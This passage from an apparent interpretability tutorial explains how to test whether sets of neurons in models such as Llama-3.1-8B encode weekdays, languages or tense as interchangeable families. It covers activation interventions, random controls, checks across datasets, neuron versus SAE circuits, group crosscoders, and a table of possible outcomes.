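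### Step 7: Move the activity and watch the prediction

The last step tests whether the model uses the neurons, as Engels and colleagues did for the circle of days. The researcher changes the seven neurons' activations at the token "Monday" to imitate Tuesday and checks whether the model's answers move forward by one day.

Gupta and colleagues changed days in the residual stream by adding the difference between two days' average activations, and the same method works for neurons:

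new activation = old activation + average for Tuesday − average for Monday

Suppose the Monday neuron averages 1.0 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, and the Tuesday neuron has the reverse. In one prompt about Monday, their activations are 1.1 and 0.5. The change subtracts 0.6 from the Monday neuron and adds 0.6 to the Tuesday neuron, giving 0.5 and 1.1. This keeps the effect of the prompt's other words, whereas replacing the activations with Tuesday's averages would erase it.

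One should compare the result with a change of the same total size to seven random neurons in the same layer. Such controls can change the conclusion. When Gupta and colleagues moved a day's representation up to halfway around the circle towards its neighbour, the model's predicted hour for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in another direction, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

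Changing the neurons may have little effect even if they form a family, because the attention layers and other neurons also carry information about the day. Feucht and colleagues had to multiply the strength of one intervention by ten to control the answers. Setting their 28 neurons to zero, however, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Trying both interventions would help distinguish neurons that the model doesn't use from neurons that are only part of a larger mechanism.

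Even if seven neurons each represent one day and have no particular order, replacing Monday's activity with Tuesday's should make the model answer as if the question had mentioned Tuesday, so that result wouldn't by itself prove a cycle. Setting the Monday neuron to zero and looking at the model's errors might reveal more. The order matters if the model confuses Monday mainly with Sunday and Tuesday, and probably doesn't if the errors spread evenly over all six other days.

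A weekday test should score the step from Sunday to Monday separately. In Feucht and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.2% of weekday questions correctly when the answer came later in the same Monday-to-Sunday week, but only 64.9% when the count passed Sunday. Keeping only the questions the model answers correctly would therefore discard many of the cases that distinguish a cycle from a line.

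Interventions are more controversial when they test directions rather than individual neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that changing activations within a chosen subspace can create an illusion of understanding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that intuitive explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions seen in practice come from the earlier paper's training and evaluation methods. On either view, a direction found on one set of prompts should have the predicted effect on another set.

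### Testing the neurons on other text

Matched prompts can't reveal everything that makes a neuron fire. Suppose the Monday neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "Monday", which occurs once in 5,000 tokens, and 0.5 on an unrelated phrase, which occurs once in 500. Over 5,000 tokens, its activations add up to 2.0 on "Monday" and 5.0 on the other phrase, so only 29% of its activity comes from "Monday". The neuron could still pass every test above because none of the prompts contains the other phrase.

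Looking at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly isn't enough to rule this out. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the top texts for neuron 221 in BERT, an earlier language model, suggested a clear but different meaning in each dataset. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they described historical events and began with dates. In fiction, they were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

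Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 randomly chosen BERT neurons. The annotators agreed that the sentences shared a pattern for 20 of the neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. But the neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, and random directions produced patterns just as convincing as those of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion that a neuron encodes a single concept partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together.

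The "neurons" in "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" are coordinates of the final layer's output, not units of an MLP's hidden layer. An activation function gives hidden units a special status that random directions lack, so the illusion may be weaker for hidden units. The paper's advice to test several datasets still applies. For weekdays, these could include news, fiction, calendars and computer code, with a separate table for each. One should sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and measure how much of each neuron's total activity occurs on text that mentions no day.

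If the Monday neuron also responds to an unrelated phrase and the Tuesday neuron has no matching response, the seven neurons are a family only on text about days. The finding may still be useful if the researcher states this restriction.

### Neurons or SAE features?

The procedure also works for SAE features. Researchers used to have a strong reason to prefer features, because they expected any description using neurons to need far too many of them. Arora and colleagues challenge that expectation by comparing circuits (here, the sets of neurons or features that a model needs for a task).

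Their main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". For each of four versions of the task, they found circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 40. They measured the model's preference for the correct verb when everything outside the circuit had its average activation:

faithfulness = (preference with circuit − preference with nothing) ÷ (preference of full model − preference with nothing)

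"With nothing" means every unit has its average activation. If the preference is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with nothing, then faithfulness is 0.95. They also set the circuit's units to their average activations and left the rest of the model intact, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, which made neuron circuits about as small and accurate as SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the activations of all the neurons. Using the activations before they were mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and using RelP closed most of the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

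In a second experiment, suppressing a small group of neurons associated with Texas made the model name another state's capital when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing a single neuron associated with saying a capital changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. If other states have neurons that match the Texas ones, these neurons would be a natural set to test for a family in which any two members can be exchanged.

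Starting with neurons also avoids training a second network. But even in a small circuit, one quantity may be spread over several neurons. In Llama's addition circuit, for example, several neurons with the same period jointly identify the answer. If the neuron table shows no family, SAE features or directions are the next candidates. The SAE should be trained more than once to check that its day features aren't an accident of one training run.

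### A group crosscoder for text

Gorton suggests that group crosscoders could work for other transformations and kinds of data, though the published experiments use only images. In a test on weekdays, the input would be the activations of an MLP layer at the token for a day, and the target would be the activations for all seven versions of the sentence, one for each day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the target would have seven blocks of 14,336 entries, or 100,352 entries. A feature for Monday should then match a feature for Tuesday after the blocks of one are shifted by one place.

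Such a match would not be evidence for a cycle, because moving the blocks would line up the features just as well if the researcher put the versions in a scrambled order, such as Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday. This is the identity-matrix problem again. Rotations of an image have a natural order, but the researcher can list words in any order.

The similarities between the blocks of a single feature are more informative. The 7 × 7 grid of similarities will be graded if the blocks for neighbouring days are more alike than those for distant days, but will have only two values if all pairs of different days are equally similar. The grid measures the geometry of the layer's activations, so the researcher would still have to check whether the pattern belongs to individual neurons.

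The training text should also be limited to sentences that mention a day. Most sentences do not, so their seven versions would be identical, and a crosscoder trained on ordinary text would mostly learn features that ignore the transformation. Features learned from the selected sentences could behave differently elsewhere, so one should then measure them on ordinary text.

### Languages, tense and the possible outcomes

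Suppose a researcher picks one neuron for each of five languages and makes a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each language. If the neurons form an exact family, the table would have one value along the diagonal, for each neuron's response to its own language, and another value everywhere else. Large diagonal entries are likely even without a family, because the researcher picked each neuron for its response to one language. Responses to individual sentences are more useful evidence. If the French neuron responds weakly to a particular French sentence, the German neuron should respond weakly to its German translation.

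With only two tenses, present and past, shifting by one place is the same operation as swapping them, so there is no point in comparing groups. The test should use many verbs, some of them held out. For each verb, the present-tense neuron's response to "walks" should match the past-tense neuron's response to "walked", and the present-tense neuron's response to "walked" should match the past-tense neuron's response to "walks". Testing verbs such as "put", which can have the same form in both tenses, would show whether the neurons respond to the sentence's meaning or only to the word's spelling.

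| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The day neurons lose their preferences on new sentences | The search selected noise |
| Each neuron fires for one day, with matching responses in every sentence | A family under any exchange of days, with no evidence of a cycle |
| Responses are graded and the cyclic table predicts new sentences best | A cyclic family, at least on text about days |
| Activations have two values, but each neuron promotes the next day | A cycle in the neurons' effects |
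| The pattern holds except between Sunday and Monday | A line or a numerical code, not a weekly cycle |
| Neurons repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps | Number neurons that the model also uses for days |
| The table fits, but changing the neurons has no effect | A possible family that the model doesn't need for these questions |
| The table fits on one dataset only | A family restricted to that kind of text, or an illusion |
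| Neurons fail, but SAE features or directions pass | A family of features spread over several neurons |
| Language neurons have matching responses to translated sentences | A family under exchange of languages |
| Two neurons swap responses across many held-out verbs | A two-member family for tense |
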